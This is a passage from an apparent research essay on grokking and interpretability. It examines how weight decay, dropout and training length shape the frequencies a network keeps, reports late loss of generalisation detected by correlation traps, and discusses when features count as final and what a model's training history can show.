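A penalty on large weights makes a solution larger, according to Schiffman, because spreading the same work over more frequencies can reduce the sum of squared weights. Suppose the correct answer needs a lead of 10 points and every frequency contributes points in proportion to its weight. Five frequencies with a weight of 2 each have a total penalty of 5 × 2² = 20, while 25 frequencies with a weight of 0.4 each have a total penalty of 25 × 0.4² = 4.

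The result depends on that proportionality. If a frequency's contribution is instead the product of equal weights in three layers, each weight is the cube root of the contribution. The penalty is then

$$3n\left(\frac{10}{n}\right)^{2/3}$$

for n frequencies, which gives about 24 for five frequencies and 41 for 25. Weight decay would now favour fewer frequencies. In a transformer, a frequency has to pass through several layers of weights, so Schiffman's assumption needs a direct check.

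Such a check matters because Ding and colleagues found the opposite trend, with fewer frequencies surviving as weight decay increased, and because the networks of Nanda and colleagues ended with three to five frequencies under the same weight decay of 1. Dropout might explain the difference, since it favours networks that compute the same thing in more than one way. It can't cause the growth alone, because it stayed on in the networks without weight decay, but it could act together with weight decay. Training length might also matter, since Schiffman's networks trained for about 25 times as long as they needed to generalise, compared with about four times for Nanda and colleagues' networks. Training Schiffman's networks with weight decay but no dropout would separate these two explanations.

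Schiffman's theory also predicts that networks generalise sooner when weight decay is stronger or the modulus is larger. Experiments with 12 seeds per setting fit this well, and control runs showed that larger training sets don't explain the effect of the modulus. But these results are not evidence about why a network's core grows after it generalises.

#### When generalisation itself disappears

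Longer training can also undo the general solution. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained an MLP on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to ten million steps, without weight decay in the main runs. It generalised well after about a million steps, but its test accuracy later fell substantially while its training accuracy stayed almost perfect. They found the same sequence in a one-layer transformer on modular addition and in a GPT-2-style model that had to combine two facts.

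In Prakash and Martin's experiments, a checkpoint from before generalisation and one from after its loss can have similar accuracies on both training and test data. They tell the two apart using only the weights. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix's covariance matrix, and compare them with the range expected for independent random entries. They call eigenvalues far above that range correlation traps. These were almost absent before and during generalisation and appeared as it declined.

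Shuffling the weights destroys their arrangement, so a trap must come from the values themselves, such as a few very large weights or an average far from zero. A trap therefore can't show which feature the network lost. Prakash and Martin also find that some traps are harmless.

Schiffman suggests lowering weight decay towards zero soon after a network has learned its task, to keep the solution compact and easier to interpret. However, weight decay made the late decline milder in Prakash and Martin's MLP. Lowering it might therefore preserve a simple mechanism for a while but increase the risk of losing it later. The two studies use different networks and lengths of training, so it's unclear whether both effects would occur in a single model.

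#### What "final" means

The stopping time also affects comparisons between seeds. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, five two-layer MLPs that differed only in their seed had fitted their training data by step 2,000. Three generalised at steps 22,000, 28,000 and 34,000, one at step 212,000, and one not at all within 400,000 steps. Someone who stopped training at step 30,000 would find a general solution in two of the five networks, compared with three at step 100,000 and four at step 400,000. All five transformers in the study generalised between steps 32,000 and 80,000, but only three had done so by step 50,000.

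A model's features should be called final only if further training under the same conditions doesn't change them. For a set of key frequencies, a reasonable test is to train for twice as long and check whether the same frequencies remain and whether ablating them still hurts performance. By this standard, the features in Schiffman's networks weren't final when the networks generalised, even though accuracy was already perfect. When comparing seeds, one can also choose checkpoints at the same multiple of each run's time to generalise instead of at the same step.

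If further training changes the features, a description of the earlier checkpoint is still true, but only of that checkpoint. That may be enough for someone who intends to deploy exactly those weights.

### Whether interpretation needs the history

There is a strong argument that we don't need to know a model's training history to understand how it works. Two networks with the same architecture and weights give the same outputs and respond identically to every intervention, however they were trained. If ablations and other interventions establish that a network adds numbers by rotating circles, nothing found in its earlier checkpoints can overturn this.

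Two studies support the argument. Nanda and colleagues could trace their network's history only because they already knew its final algorithm. Using only finished models, Schiffman found that a single direction in each of six language models controls whether a verb is singular or plural. In one case, reversing the activation along this direction after the phrase "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

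Interventions on a finished model can also mislead. Schiffman studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Reversing a small core at the last word changed the answer to the other name, yet removing that core left the behaviour largely intact. Performance fell towards chance only when Schiffman removed cores at both the last word and the repeated name. A researcher who tried only the first removal might have concluded that the model doesn't use the core. Removing both cores avoided this mistake without the need for an earlier checkpoint.

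Studying a model's training history addresses different questions from studying the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise lists research on complete mechanisms, on how models learn, and on the causes of their behaviour as separate orientations.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What computation produces the answers? | Interventions on the final weights |
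| Does the network use this feature now? | Ablations in the final network, including joint ones |
| Is an unused feature a remnant? | Its use at earlier checkpoints, and whether it decays with further training |
| Why did the run keep this feature and not another? | Changes to the starting weights, and copies branched from checkpoints |
| Would another run learn it? | Other seeds, compared after allowing for renaming |
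| Will the feature last? | Further training under the same conditions |

Saved checkpoints from one run are enough to answer only some of the questions about training history. They can show that frequency 14 was strong from the start, but the evidence that a strong start helps a frequency survive comes from experiments that changed the starting weights. They also can't show what would recur in another run. Even features that persist through most of Pythia's training may be specific to the runs in which researchers found them.

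Checkpoints saved during training can also make a mechanism easier to find. If two features are hard to tell apart in the finished network but formed 5,000 steps apart, a researcher can use a checkpoint from between those steps to study the earlier one without the other. Any claim about the finished network still needs a test on its final weights, because later training may have changed what the feature does.
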